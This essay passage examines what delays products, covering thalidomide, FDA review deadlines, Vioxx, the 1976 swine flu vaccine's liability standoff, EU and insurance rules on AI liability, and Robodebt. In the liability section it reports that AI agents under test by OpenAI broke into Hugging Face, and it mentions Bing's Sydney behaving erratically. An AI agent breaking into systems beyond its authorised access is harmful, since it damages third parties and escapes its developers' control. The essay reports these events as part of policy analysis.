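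The licence, in other words, controlled sales, while the harm depended on exposure. The poor records then slowed the response. In December 1961 Merrell warned only the investigators named in its application, and the FDA assumed that nobody else had the drug. The other doctors heard in February or March. (Kelsey's account gives both dates.)

In early April 1962 Kelsey and a colleague visited Helen Taussig, a heart specialist who had just spent six weeks examining affected children in Germany. According to Kelsey, Merrell had already withdrawn its application, and Taussig's evidence prompted the agency to demand the full list of doctors. Van Robays instead credits Taussig with stopping the drug's approval in the United States. Inspectors then visited the doctors one by one to collect leftover pills and ask about pregnant patients. The head of the FDA did not hear that the recall was complete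 until 20 July, almost eight months after the news from Germany.

The FDA traced ten affected American births to trial pills that Merrell had handed out without the agency's approval, and at least seven more to pills the mothers had obtained abroad. Kelsey thought there were probably not many others but did not claim the count was complete. A doctor who hands out free samples may never see the patient again, some parents kept quiet, and nobody could count the pregnancies that had ended early.

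Congress had been arguing about drug law for five or six years. After a newspaper reported the story, Congress passed the Kefauver-Harris Amendments of 1962 almost at once, and unanimously. The new law and the regulations that followed addressed the failures the case had exposed. Companies now had to submit safety information before testing a drug on people, tell the FDA who was testing it, and report alarming side effects immediately. Doctors had to obtain their patients' consent. The amendments also ended automatic approval, so a company could no longer sell a new drug just because the FDA had not responded to its application. The rules now required part of the protection that Americans had previously received by accident. They also allowed a review to last a very long time.

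### What happened under deadlines

Congress passed the Prescription Drug User Fee Act in 1992 in response to slow reviews. Drug companies pay fees to the FDA, which in return aims to decide on most applications within a set time, generally six to ten months. The fees pay for more reviewers, who can do the same checking in less time, but a deadline may push reviewers to approve a drug while they still have doubts about its safety.

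In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008) looked for signs of that pressure and found that approvals bunched in the weeks before deadlines. The odds of a later safety withdrawal were 5.5 times as high for drugs the FDA approved in the last two months before a deadline as for drugs it approved at other times. But safety withdrawals are rare, and the 95% confidence interval ran from 1.3 to 27.8, so the increase could have been modest or very large. FDA staff also disputed the data, and with so few withdrawals, reclassifying one or two drugs could change the estimate substantially. In *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (2012), Carpenter and three other colleagues again found more safety problems among drugs approved just before a deadline.

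A separate group found a weaker form of this pattern. *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (Downing and colleagues, 2017) followed 222 new drugs and biological products that the FDA approved from 2001 through 2010. The study counted safety withdrawals, new boxed warnings (the most serious kind on an American drug label) and safety announcements by the agency. At least one of these events affected 32% of the products. Events were 1.9 times as frequent among products approved close to their deadline, with a confidence interval of 1.19 to 3.05. Yet products that the FDA reviewed in under 200 days had fewer than half as many events as those with longer reviews.

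The fastest reviews did not have the worst results, as they should have if haste were the whole problem. A likely explanation is that straightforward drugs get through quickly, while reviewers argue over doubtful ones until the deadline forces a decision. In that case, the doubtful drugs might have caused trouble whenever the agency approved them. Researchers could test this by comparing drugs approved just before a deadline with equally difficult ones approved just after it. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn's main comparison group mixed early and late approvals, so it can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from the difficulty of the drug.

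Downing and colleagues also found 2.2 times as many events among drugs with accelerated approval. Unlike a fast review, accelerated approval is based on an early sign of benefit, such as a shrinking tumour. The FDA expects the company to confirm the benefit later, so less is known about the drug when it goes on sale. Joseph Ross, one of the study's authors, took the finding as a sign that persistently speeding up evaluation could compromise safety, The Hospitalist reported. He also said that the agency's safety announcements showed it was following new drugs well. Closer monitoring complicates any count of this kind because it will produce more events.

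*Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* (2026) examined 52 cancer drugs that received accelerated approval from 2011 to 2020. The FDA later took safety action on 69% of them. Most of these actions added ordinary warnings to the label, which Downing and colleagues did not count, so this percentage is not comparable to theirs. Six drugs received new boxed warnings, and two left the market for safety reasons. People with advanced cancer may reasonably accept such risks in exchange for earlier treatment.

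Other researchers found no harm from the 1992 law. In *Black Box Warnings and Drug Safety*, Begosh, Goldsmith and colleagues (2006) studied new drugs submitted between 1981 and 2006 and found no statistically significant difference in the rate of boxed warnings between those approved before the law and those approved after it. Clark Nardinelli, a co-author, later signed the FDA's reply to Carpenter. Their comparison includes every approved drug from both periods, so it avoids the problem of difficult drugs piling up before deadlines. However, there may have been an effect too small for the data to show. The study also found that drugs with many early prescriptions were more likely to receive a boxed warning. Wide use may have revealed their dangers, which would be learning by doing, but doctors and regulators may also examine popular drugs more closely.

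The timing of the safety events may matter more than any of these ratios. In Downing and colleagues' study, the median time from approval to the first event was 4.2 years. Six more months of review would seldom have revealed such a problem, unless patients in another country were already taking the drug or the reviewers used the time to demand another trial.

### Life-years and Vioxx

Slower approval also keeps useful drugs from sick people. Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008), in *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA*, tried to weigh the benefit of faster access against the lost safety. They estimated that faster access under the 1992 law and its renewal was worth 140,000 to 310,000 life-years (one life-year is one extra year of life for one person). They put the loss from drugs that the FDA approved and companies later withdrew at no more than about 56,000 life-years. They called this figure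 an extreme upper bound because they had attributed every withdrawal to the law and assumed that the withdrawn drugs helped nobody.

The two figures measure different things, though. Philipson and colleagues used sales data to estimate an economic gain of $14 billion to $31 billion and converted it into life-years, at a rate that works out to $100,000 each, rather than counting patients who lived longer because a drug arrived sooner. Between $7 billion and $11 billion of the gain went to drug companies. The patients' share comes to between 70,000 and 200,000 life-years, which is still more than 56,000. Philipson and Sun give a similar balance in money, with a gain of $18 billion to $31 billion against a loss of at most $5.6 billion to $16.6 billion.

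The estimate of the loss is much shakier because of one drug, Vioxx. Merck sold this arthritis painkiller from 1999 until 2004, when it withdrew the drug because it raised the risk of heart attacks. Philipson and colleagues put the number of deaths at 1,349, using a database of reports that patients, doctors and companies send to the FDA. Most side effects never enter that database, and the FDA warns against using it to work out how often they occur. Under-reporting is especially likely with a drug like Vioxx, because a heart attack in an elderly patient with arthritis doesn't make a doctor look for a cause the way a baby born without arms does.

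David Graham, a scientist at the FDA, and his colleagues used a different method in *The Lancet* in 2005. They compared patients of a large Californian health provider who took Vioxx with those who took other painkillers, and applied the difference in risk to the number of American prescriptions. They estimated that Vioxx caused 88,000 to 140,000 additional cases of serious heart disease. If 44% of these were fatal, Vioxx killed about 39,000 to 62,000 people, at least 28 times as many as Philipson and colleagues calculated. Sandra Kweder, another FDA official, objected that these were not real deaths but the output of a model built on assumptions. The estimate does depend on assumptions, but counting only reported deaths also assumes that nearly all the deaths were reported.

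Philipson and colleagues assumed that each person killed by Vioxx lost 16.2 years of life. At that rate, the higher death toll amounts to roughly 630,000 to 1,000,000 lost life-years. The loss from Vioxx alone then exceeds the whole estimated gain from faster approval, and the 1992 law appears to have done more harm than good. In dollar terms, the lowest estimate of the Vioxx loss is about $32 billion, just above the highest estimate of the gain.

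This reversal assumes that there would have been no Vioxx deaths without the law, but nobody knows what a slower FDA would have done. If a longer review had uncovered the heart risk and kept Vioxx off the market, the law is responsible for all of the deaths. If the FDA had approved Vioxx a year later and the danger had still come to light in 2004, the drug would have been on sale for four years instead of five. Assuming steady use, that would have saved about a fifth of the lost life-years, or 125,000 to 200,000, which overlaps with the estimated gain. If both the launch and the discovery had come a year later, the delay would have saved hardly anyone. The minimum share of the Vioxx losses that the law must have caused to do net harm ranges from 14% to 49%, depending on which estimates one pairs.

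The result depends so heavily on one drug because harm is spread very unevenly across drugs. Most withdrawn drugs reach few people or injure few of those they reach. Vioxx had a very large number of users and modestly raised their risk of a common and often fatal illness. A study of the same law over a period without such a drug would probably find a clear benefit, but regulators would learn little from it about the chance of another Vioxx. Asking which drugs could do this kind of damage seems more useful than asking whether approval in general is too fast or too slow.

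### Reviews in one or two months

The FDA has since tried to go much faster. In June 2025 it announced the Commissioner's National Priority Voucher, a pilot scheme to cut review times from 10–12 months to 1–2 months. To qualify, a drug had to serve at least one national priority, such as a large unmet medical need, domestic manufacturing or affordability. When the FDA named the first nine recipients, it reserved the right to take longer, for example if an application was incomplete. McGovern (2026), in *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program*, reports that 22 drugs received vouchers and that 12 of them have won approval, several at least eight months sooner than they otherwise would have. Legally, these drugs had to meet the same safety and effectiveness standards as any other.

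Critics doubted that reviewers could apply those standards in the time. Peter Stein, a former head of the FDA's Office of New Drugs, called the timeline almost "an insult to the FDA reviewers", according to the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society (RAPS). Ross, who co-wrote the Downing study, told RAPS that layoffs and resignations would make it hard for the agency to meet even its existing deadlines. The user-fee law had at least paid for extra staff. In June 2026, signatories to a letter posted on the website of the consumer group CSPI (2026) told the FDA that the short timeline endangered consumers, and objected to the political priorities in the selection of drugs.

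It is too early to say whether they were right about safety. No approval under the scheme is more than 18 months old, and the typical safety problem in Downing and colleagues' study took more than four years to appear.

The approved drugs also differ greatly in how much harm a missed problem could do. One is Otarmeni, a gene therapy for a rare form of inherited deafness, which few people will receive. Another is a higher dose of the weight-loss drug Wegovy, whose active ingredient doctors already know well. But the list also includes Foundayo, a new weight-loss pill, and Lipfendra, a new kind of cholesterol pill. Millions of people could take these for years, as they did Vioxx, and slow-acting harm to the heart or liver could be hard to tell from the illnesses such patients already have. If the FDA wanted to save time where mistakes would do the least harm, it would treat these two groups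 differently, but none of the scheme's five priorities concerns how many people will take a drug, or how quickly.

The pilot scheme may already be over. Its champion, the FDA commissioner Marty Makary, left in May 2026, and the agency has awarded no vouchers since. On 12 November Reuters reported that the FDA had shelved the scheme, and quoted one source as saying that new applications do not advance. The health department denies this and says that the agency is revising the scheme after a public hearing. According to McGovern's summary of the report, the FDA's career scientists are again in charge of the timetable for the nine drugs still in it.

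Philipson wants to shorten far more of the process than the review. In a 2026 report for Unleash Prosperity, a free-market policy group, he and his co-authors estimate that bringing drugs to patients a year sooner would create more than $10 trillion in value. He told Fox Business, in *The overlooked reason why new drugs take so long*, that a drug takes about a decade to get through the process, and that most of that time is spent testing effectiveness rather than safety. The report also recommends using AI more in drug reviews, which could shorten the reviews but not the trials.

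He is right that the trials take most of the time, but they also produce much of the safety evidence, because doctors watch the participants for months or years. A shorter FDA review gives up whatever evidence might have emerged elsewhere in the meantime, while shorter trials would give up observations that perhaps nobody else is making. Evidence of safety is also hard to separate from evidence of effectiveness in practice. In 1960 the law required Merrell to show only that thalidomide was safe, yet Kelsey's first objection was that the company had not properly supported its claims about how well the drug worked.

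## Liability: the 1976 swine flu vaccine and AI today

An agency delays a product because an official has decided that it must wait, but liability can delay one without anyone making that decision. The law allows the sale, but the people who would have to pay for an accident won't go ahead. In the summer of 1976, this kept about 100 million doses of American flu vaccine in vats, although the president had called for everyone to receive it. The delay probably protected few people from the rare and serious side effect that the vaccine later turned out to have, so it was a less successful safety buffer than it looks. The insurers who caused the delay were worried about something else.

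### From a future lawsuit to a present delay

A company that may have to pay for harm first looks at what courts have awarded in similar cases, then seeks insurance. An insurer that can estimate the likely claims charges a premium, which the company passes on to its customers. Philipson and Sun cite Manning's estimate that liability, at its peak, accounted for about 90% of the price of a childhood vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. Manning compared the vaccine's price with that of a version without the whooping cough component, which cost very little to make but had led to many lawsuits.

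An insurer that can't estimate the claims may exclude the product from the company's policy, or refuse to cover it at any price. The company can then risk its own money, give up the product or persuade someone else to take the risk. The buyer might agree to reimburse the company for claims (indemnify it), or customers might agree to bear their own losses. A finished, lawful product can sit in storage while the two sides negotiate the contract.

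A rough formula shows what drives the company's caution. Suppose that a product injures each user with probability p, and that each injury causes a loss of h. A share t of the injured people trace the harm to the product and win full compensation. A share f of all users also blame the product for something it did not cause, and each of those claims costs c to investigate and defend. Then

expected cost to the company per user = t·p·h + f·c

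The expected harm per user is p·h. If every victim wins compensation and nobody makes a baseless claim, the company pays for exactly the harm it does. In practice it may pay much less or much more.

A company pays too little when victims can't trace the harm. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) lists screening job applicants among the commercial uses of AI. If a screening tool wrongly rejects one good candidate in fifty, those candidates get ordinary rejection letters and have no particular reason to sue. A company also pays too little when it can't cover the damage. A start-up with $5 million can lose no more than $5 million, whether its product does $10 million of damage or $10 billion.

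Some losses are too large for insurers as well. Fire insurance works because few houses burn down in any one year, so the premiums from the rest can cover them. But a flaw in a product that everybody uses can injure thousands of people at once. Insurers may therefore cap what they will pay, which leaves the rest to the company, the government or the victims. No insurer or company could pay for a catastrophe that killed a large part of the population, so the threat of a lawsuit gives a company little extra reason to prevent such a catastrophe.

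Baseless claims have the opposite effect. Their cost, f·c, grows with the number of users but does not depend on how dangerous the product is. American insurers feared this kind of cost in 1976.

### A vaccine that nobody would insure

In early 1976 a flu outbreak among army recruits at Fort Dix, New Jersey, killed one recruit. Scientists found that some had a type of virus known in pigs and similar to the one behind the 1918 pandemic. It had spread to more than 200 recruits, and people under 50 had no antibodies to it, according to *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (Sencer and Millar, 2006). David Sencer was then director of the Center for Disease Control (CDC), the federal public health agency, and Donald Millar ran its vaccination effort. Sencer proposed vaccinating the whole population before winter, and President Gerald Ford announced the programme on 24 March.

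*The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978) uses documents and interviews to reconstruct what followed. Joseph Califano, the next health secretary, requested the study. Its chapter *Liability* begins the insurance story with *Reyes v. Wyeth*, in which an appeals court in 1974 upheld a $200,000 award to a baby who had caught polio after receiving a vaccine. The court held that the manufacturer, Wyeth, had not adequately warned of the danger. Wyeth had packed a printed warning in its cartons, and experts had testified that the vaccine did not cause this case of polio.

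CDC staff concluded that the government should take over the manufacturers' duty to warn, reimburse them for claims or compensate victims directly. They proposed legislation in January 1976, just before the Fort Dix outbreak, but more senior officials blocked it. Some worried about setting a precedent for other health programmes, and one did not believe that liability would drive manufacturers out of the vaccine business.

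On 8 April an insurer told Merck, one of the four companies due to make the swine flu vaccine, that its cover would exclude the vaccine from 1 July. The other three got similar notices around the start of May. The president of the insurers' trade association mentioned the problem to the White House budget director on 12 April, but the message apparently went no further. Government lawyers spent the spring negotiating with the manufacturers over the duty to warn, and nobody at the health department contacted the insurers directly.

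Merrell, the company that had tried to bring thalidomide to the United States, broke off the talks on 24 May. It would not proceed unless the government indemnified it against everything except its own negligence. Merrell was the smallest of the four manufacturers but was due to make a quarter of the vaccine. On 25 June Leslie Cheek, the insurers' representative in Washington, telephoned health officials to say that no manufacturer would be insured after 30 June. The companies kept making vaccine for the time being but would not bottle it, which ended any hope of vaccinating people in July or August.

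The insurers feared the cost of handling claims more than large awards. Their contracts required them to defend the manufacturers in court against even baseless claims. The government wanted to vaccinate some 200 million people in an election year, and Americans were increasingly willing to sue. If one in a thousand of those vaccinated had made a baseless claim and each claim had cost $1,000 to handle (both figures are illustrative), the bill would have been $200 million, compared with the about $100 million the government was paying for the vaccine itself.

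The insurers also had no experience from which to calculate a premium. Neustadt and Fineberg write that these firms "were in business to spread risk, not take it". Their chronology records a memo of 22 July in which the trade association said that the industry had lost more than $7 billion worldwide on product liability in 1974 and 1975, and that the government ought to defend all the claims.

### How an unrelated disease ended the deadlock

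At a congressional hearing on 28 June, Representative Henry Waxman asked whether the insurers were using the threat of a pandemic to "blackmail the American people" into paying higher rates. The committee told the health department to solve the problem by contract. The department's lawyers tried, but federal law barred them from making open-ended promises to pay.

Under pressure from Congress, the insurers tried to set up a pool in late July. According to the chapter *Legislation*, American companies agreed to cover the first layer of losses, for high fees. Nobody would cover losses above $12.5 million per manufacturer, and the plan collapsed. Merrell had already stopped production. About 100 million doses were stored in bulk and would take weeks to turn into injections. Nobody in the world had caught swine flu for six months.

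Then, in early August, newspapers reported that people who had attended an American Legion convention in Pennsylvania were dying of an unknown respiratory disease. For four days swine flu seemed a possible cause. Health officials and congressional staff drafted a new bill over a weekend, and a House subcommittee approved it on 3 August. On 5 August the CDC announced that the disease, by then known as Legionnaires' disease, was not swine flu. A House committee put the bill aside, but Ford and its supporters in the Senate kept pushing for it. Both chambers passed it on 10 August, although House members had no copies of it, and Ford signed it on 12 August.

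Under the new law, anyone who believed the vaccine had injured them had to claim against the federal government, which could then try to recover the money from a negligent manufacturer. Victims could still sue, but the government would deal with baseless claims. The insurers returned once the risk was smaller and easier to calculate, and collected $8.5 million in premiums for covering the manufacturers against negligence.

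The law took effect with the new financial year on 1 October, so nobody could receive the vaccine before then. Liability was the main reason for the late start, but one company had also made two million doses from the wrong virus, and researchers were still working out the right dose for children.

### Eleven weeks of vaccination

Between 1 October and 16 December, more than 40 million American civilians received the vaccine. Sencer and Millar put the number at 45 million. Either figure is about twice the previous record for a flu season but far short of the whole population.

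In November a Minnesota doctor reported that a patient had developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that causes spreading paralysis and is sometimes fatal, after vaccination. About 5,000 Americans already developed it each year, and the first CDC doctor to hear of the case was not interested. But Denton Peterson, the state official who had called the CDC, searched the medical literature and found earlier reports of the syndrome after flu vaccination. He told Neustadt and Fineberg that he and his colleagues felt they "were sitting on a bomb". By 2 December Minnesota had three more cases and Alabama had three.

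The CDC surveyed neurologists in eleven states and found that the syndrome was more common among vaccinated people. On 13 December, most of the experts Sencer consulted still thought the programme should continue. Three days later they recommended suspending it. Officials had realised that they would have to warn people of the danger on the consent form, but they could not describe the risk because they had not yet measured it. The duty to warn, which had contributed to the summer's delay, now helped to stop the programme quickly. The absence of swine flu also made the decision easier.

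*Guillain-Barre syndrome following vaccination in the National Influenza Immunization Program* (1979) counted 1,098 patients who fell ill between October and the end of January, 532 of whom had recently received the vaccine. It estimated the additional risk at just under one case per 100,000 vaccinations, which comes to roughly 400 extra cases among the 40 to 45 million people vaccinated. An early estimate put the risk of death at one in two million, or about 20 deaths.

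### Did the delay protect anybody?

The summer's delay did not help anyone discover the side effect. Americans had learned about thalidomide because Europeans were already taking it, but hardly anyone took the swine flu vaccine while it sat in vats. The government had planned its first trials for 3,000 volunteers, and at a risk of one in 100,000, only about one such trial in 33 would produce even one extra case. Sencer and Millar concluded that such reactions come to light only when large numbers of people receive a vaccine.

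The latency was short. The CDC reported that in 48 of 60 cases among vaccinated people, illness began 8 to 28 days after injection. If vaccination had begun in July at the same speed, the alarm would probably have come in September, after a similar number of injections. In terms of the simple model, the delay postponed the whole rollout without slowing it.

Somebody could have used this time to look for the case reports that Peterson found in November. They were already available in July, but the insurers were estimating the cost of lawsuits and had no particular reason to look for them. A few old reports would not have proved that the new vaccine was dangerous, but they might have led the CDC to ask neurologists to watch for the syndrome from the first day, which could have allowed a faster response. At the programme's average pace, each week of vaccination added roughly 35 cases of the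 syndrome.

Waxman had complained that the insurers wanted three or four times their usual rate for a vaccine without significant risk. The insurers may still have been right about the price, because of a risk they did not know about, Guillain-Barré syndrome. If each victim had received as much as the baby in the *Reyes* case, the expected compensation would have been about $2 a dose, while the government was paying roughly 50 cents a dose for the vaccine. Many people recover from the syndrome, so the average payment might have been much smaller, but even a quarter of that $2 would have equalled the price of the vaccine.

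The delay may also have helped through lucky timing. When the side effect came to light in December, the flu season had begun without swine flu, and Ford readily agreed to stop. Had it come to light in September, with the whole winter still ahead, he might well have continued, and many more people would then have received the vaccine.

### Evidence that nobody used

The delay did provide useful evidence that swine flu was not spreading. Most specialists sensed that the danger was falling week by week. On 19 July Ford asked Theodore Cooper, the government's senior health official, whether anything had changed since March. Cooper said that nothing had, and that a pandemic was still "possible" and its probability "unknown". Ford concluded that the programme had to go on.

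Cooper's answer was correct on its own terms, but Neustadt and Fineberg point out that an unknown probability can never fall, so six months without a case could not change the decision. They blame the way officials had framed the choice in March. Manufacturers had to start production quickly because they grew the vaccine in fertilised hens' eggs and were about to slaughter the roosters. But nobody had to decide yet whether to inject the whole population. Sencer's proposal combined the two decisions, so the production deadline seemed to apply to both.

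Neustadt and Fineberg would have separated the decision to make the vaccine from the decision to use it, and written down in advance what evidence would change the plan. Russell Alexander, one of the government's vaccine advisers, had asked roughly what that evidence would be, and in May he suggested postponing the final decision to vaccinate until the disease reappeared. The virologist Albert Sabin publicly called for stockpiling the vaccine. Officials rejected the idea because they feared that the flu would spread faster than they could vaccinate people. The insurers unintentionally created a stockpile anyway by refusing liability cover, but it was a poor one because the vaccine had not been bottled.

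The delay nearly ended a programme that nobody in charge was willing to stop. Some of the people who had to run it were secretly sorry when Congress rescued it. Many of them now doubted a pandemic was coming and had hoped Congress would fail to act and spare them the work.

### If the pandemic had come

Swine flu never spread, but in a pandemic the same delay would have looked very different. In 1918, according to Sencer and Millar, the first outbreak struck an army camp in April and the disease spread widely from late summer. In June 1976 the manufacturers expected to deliver 80 million doses by 1 October, but because of the delay, nobody had been vaccinated by then.

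Suppose a pandemic would have killed one unvaccinated person in 10,000, and the vaccine would have prevented half of those deaths. These figures are illustrative, and the 1918 pandemic was far deadlier. Vaccinating 80 million people in time would then have saved 4,000 lives, while the side effect would have killed about 40. Counting only deaths, vaccinating people in advance would have been worthwhile if the chance of such a pandemic was more than 1%.

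Sencer and Millar similarly argue that the benefit would have "eclipsed" the risk if the virus had been spreading. They were defending their own programme, but the arithmetic supports them. It does not show that vaccinating everyone was better than keeping bottled vaccine ready in every state. That would have depended on how quickly health workers could vaccinate people once an outbreak began, and local health departments performed very differently that autumn. Some small states vaccinated 80% of their adults, and others no more than 10%.

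Sencer and Millar believe that the manufacturers' demand for protection also persuaded the public that something was wrong with the vaccine. By the end of August, only about 53% of Americans intended to get it. Lower uptake turned out to spare some people a dangerous side effect, but it would have killed others in a pandemic, and the insurers' refusal gave no indication of how likely either was.

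### Who pays when AI does harm

Liability for AI is changing fastest in Europe. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) revises the liability rules for defective products that reach the market from 9 December 2026. Under the directive, software counts as a product, including AI systems but excluding some free and open-source software. Victims do not have to prove that the maker was careless. Januschewsky (2026) writes in *Neue Produkthaftung*, an article for small Austrian businesses, that the maker of an AI tool will be liable in the same way as the maker of a kettle. Online platforms can be liable too, according to the European Parliament's summary of the law, *Liability for defective products*.

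The directive should make companies more careful with AI that can injure people, such as software in a medical device. It will do less to restrain AI agents that place orders or move money. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains that a company selling an agent under its own brand will be liable for harm to people, but not for money the agent loses. It adds that JPMorgan leaves its clients to bear an AI agent's losses. Such a contract removes much of the bank's reason to wait, and the client may be less able to judge the risk.

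The starting date also gives companies worried about the new liability a reason to launch before 9 December rather than delay. Products already on the market by then stay under the old rules unless a later substantial modification or update brings them under the new ones (Product Law Perspective, 2026). The advantage may not last, since companies update AI products often.

A directive takes effect through national laws, which can also be delayed. Januschewsky reported on 4 December that the Austrian government had not yet sent its bill to parliament. He is also a developer and planned to begin testing his first app with outside users in mid-December. He wrote that the new rules affected him directly, but he was not postponing the test. One small developer is weak evidence, but his case shows that a person can take liability seriously and still go ahead.

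The European Commission also proposed a separate directive on AI liability in 2022, but withdrew it in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a debate in the European Parliament in October 2026 over whether to revive it. Socialist and Green members want AI companies to be liable for harm as other manufacturers are. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, replied that the EU's AI Act already provides a full set of rules, although parts of it are not yet in force.

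Part of the dispute concerns harm done before a product goes on sale. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A law about products on the market may not cover such a case, and Kim van Sparrentak, a Green member, wants a new act to cover testing and development. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that incidents with agents have intensified the debate over who is responsible during testing. After the break-in, OpenAI's Sam Altman suggested his own liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks without human help.

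California sued OpenAI under existing law on 16 November 2026, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the *Los Angeles Times* reported. If the state wins, developers will have a stronger financial reason to hold back risky tests as well as risky products. The suit could affect their plans before any judgment, and its effect will depend on how the likely penalty compares with what a company gains by moving quickly.

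Courts must also decide who is responsible when an AI system acts for somebody else. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's website chatbot had given a passenger wrong advice about a refund, and the airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal disagreed and ordered the airline to pay about C$800. That case was easy because it involved one company and its own website. An AI agent may run on one firm's model inside another firm's product and follow a customer's vague instructions, and each of the three can then blame the others. Such disputes make compensation slower and less certain, which weakens the incentive to be careful. But they also make the risk harder for insurers to calculate, which could lead them to refuse cover, as in 1976.

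### Insurers are excluding AI, often unnoticed

Insurers have begun to exclude AI risks from their policies. In August, Jergler (2026) reported in *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* that they seemed to be preparing to do so. By November, the exclusions were spreading through general liability policies and those that cover professional mistakes, according to Lucas (2026) in *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI*.

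Other policies do not mention AI at all. *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) describes a divided market without a clear standard, where this silence could lead to disputes over claims. An earlier article by Rosanes, *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*, warned that insurers had never designed conventional policies for AI agents. John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, said that a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

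In 1976 confusion of this sort stopped production, but the insurers' notices then concerned a single vaccine, went to four companies and gave a date. Each company knew what it was about to lose and could refuse to continue. AI exclusions are reaching a great many businesses that merely use AI, and most have not checked their policies, according to Lucas. Erin Kenneally, whose company plans to sell insurers the evidence they need to price AI risks, makes the same point in Hinton (2026), *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover*. She has a commercial interest in the problem, but two trade publications describe the same pattern.

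A business that wrongly believes it has insurance has no reason to slow down. The exclusion then shifts the loss to the business, or to the people it harmed if it can't pay, without making anyone more careful beforehand. This could change quickly if an insurer refused to pay one large claim, because other businesses would then read their own policies. Some might switch off an AI tool or stop buying new ones until they found cover.

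It is not yet clear whether liability has delayed any particular AI deployment. The swine flu delay is easy to document because the insurers sent dated notices and the manufacturers then refused to bottle a finished vaccine. Comparable evidence for AI would be a company that postponed a launch, kept a product out of Europe or left a working system unused because it could not get insurance. The worries that brokers and lawyers have raised could already be delaying purchases without making the news. But the unnoticed exclusions, the contracts that pass losses to customers and the newness of the European rules suggest that liability still does little to slow deployment.

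Some companies hope to insure AI agents without slowing them down. *AI exclusions are spreading* (Insurance Business, 2026) reports that Harbor, a San Francisco start-up, has raised $10 million to monitor every agent a business runs, block harmful actions before they happen and cover the remaining risk with its own money. If the monitoring works, it would replace delay with inspection. It would also make businesses more willing to use agents, just as the return of insurance in August 1976 allowed the vaccine to be released. Whether this is safer depends on Harbor's ability to recognise harmful actions that neither it nor its customers have seen before.

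## Institutional inertia: what manual steps and staggered adoption prevent

A licensed and insured product can still take a year to get into one organisation. Suppose a housing association with several thousand tenants wants an AI tool that reads repair requests and ranks them by urgency. The tool often wrongly ranks reports of a gas smell near the bottom when they are written in broken English. Several groups will check the tool before all the tenants depend on it, each looking for something different.

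| Step | Who looks at the product | What they could notice | What they usually miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase request | The manager who wants the tool and whoever holds the budget | That it costs too much, or that the association already owns something similar | Whether it works, because the request tends to repeat the supplier's figures |
| Security and legal review | Security staff and lawyers | Weak protection of tenants' data, unfair contract terms, a use that the law forbids | Wrong rankings, and changes that the supplier makes after the review |
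| Connection to data | Technicians | Missing records, mismatched names, access to files the tool doesn't need | Data that arrives intact but means something different from what the tool's makers assumed |
| Pilot | A few users, and anyone who compares the rankings with what the repairs turned out to be | Frequent mistakes in ordinary cases | Rare mistakes, slow harm, and problems that arise only at full volume |
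| Training | Trainers and the staff who will use the tool | Confusing screens, or no way to overrule a ranking | Mistakes that look plausible |
| Wider use | All the staff and tenants | Almost anything, including rare mistakes | The pattern, because complaints reach different desks |

The first three groups mostly read documents or check connections, and the gas flaw does not appear in any document. Only the pilot gives the association a fair chance of finding it before wider use, and only if a tenant with broken English reports gas during those weeks and somebody compares the tool's ranking with what the engineer found. Testers also tend to use a product in the ways they expect it to be used. Narayanan and Kapoor's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute mentions Sydney, an early version of the Bing chatbot that behaved erratically in long conversations. Its developers had evidently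 not expected conversations to run beyond a handful of messages.

Besides these inspections, manual steps limit how many decisions can be made, and organisations adopt a system at different times because they complete the rollout at different speeds. Australia's Robodebt scheme removed a limit on the number of decisions. Hospitals could switch on Epic's sepsis tool without first testing it on their own patients. The security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty file to its customers all at once.

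### Robodebt: from 20,000 reviews a year to 20,000 notices a week

Centrelink, Australia's benefits service, pays people according to what they earn each fortnight, so anyone who under-reports their earnings is overpaid. From 2004 the Department of Human Services, which ran Centrelink, compared recipients' reports with what employers had told the tax office. Richard Glenn, the acting Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the government, describes this process in *Centrelink’s automated debt raising and recovery system* (2017). The comparison produced about 300,000 mismatches a year. Staff had time to investigate only about 20,000, so they picked those with the highest risk.

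An officer read the file and contacted the recipient. If the mismatch remained, the officer asked the employer exactly when the recipient had earned the money. The Parliament of Australia's *Data matching* also describes this step. The figure was 20,000 because the department couldn't afford to do more, not because anyone had chosen it to protect people.

In 2015 the department began to replace this procedure with the scheme later known as Robodebt. A royal commission, a public inquiry that can compel evidence, later examined the scheme, and *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) reproduces much of its account. The department stopped asking employers and told recipients to explain the mismatch themselves, sometimes for work done five years earlier, although its own website had advised people to keep payslips for only six months. If recipients did not reply, or only confirmed the total,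 the system spread the total evenly over the period the employer had given, often the whole year.

Suppose a student is unemployed from July to December and correctly declares no earnings. From January to June she earns A$1,000 a fortnight, or A$13,000 in all. Averaged over the year, this is A$500 a fortnight, so she appears to have hidden A$500 in every fortnight of her unemployment. The department demands some of her benefits back. But the law based benefits on what people actually earned in each fortnight, so an average alone could not prove that anyone owed money.

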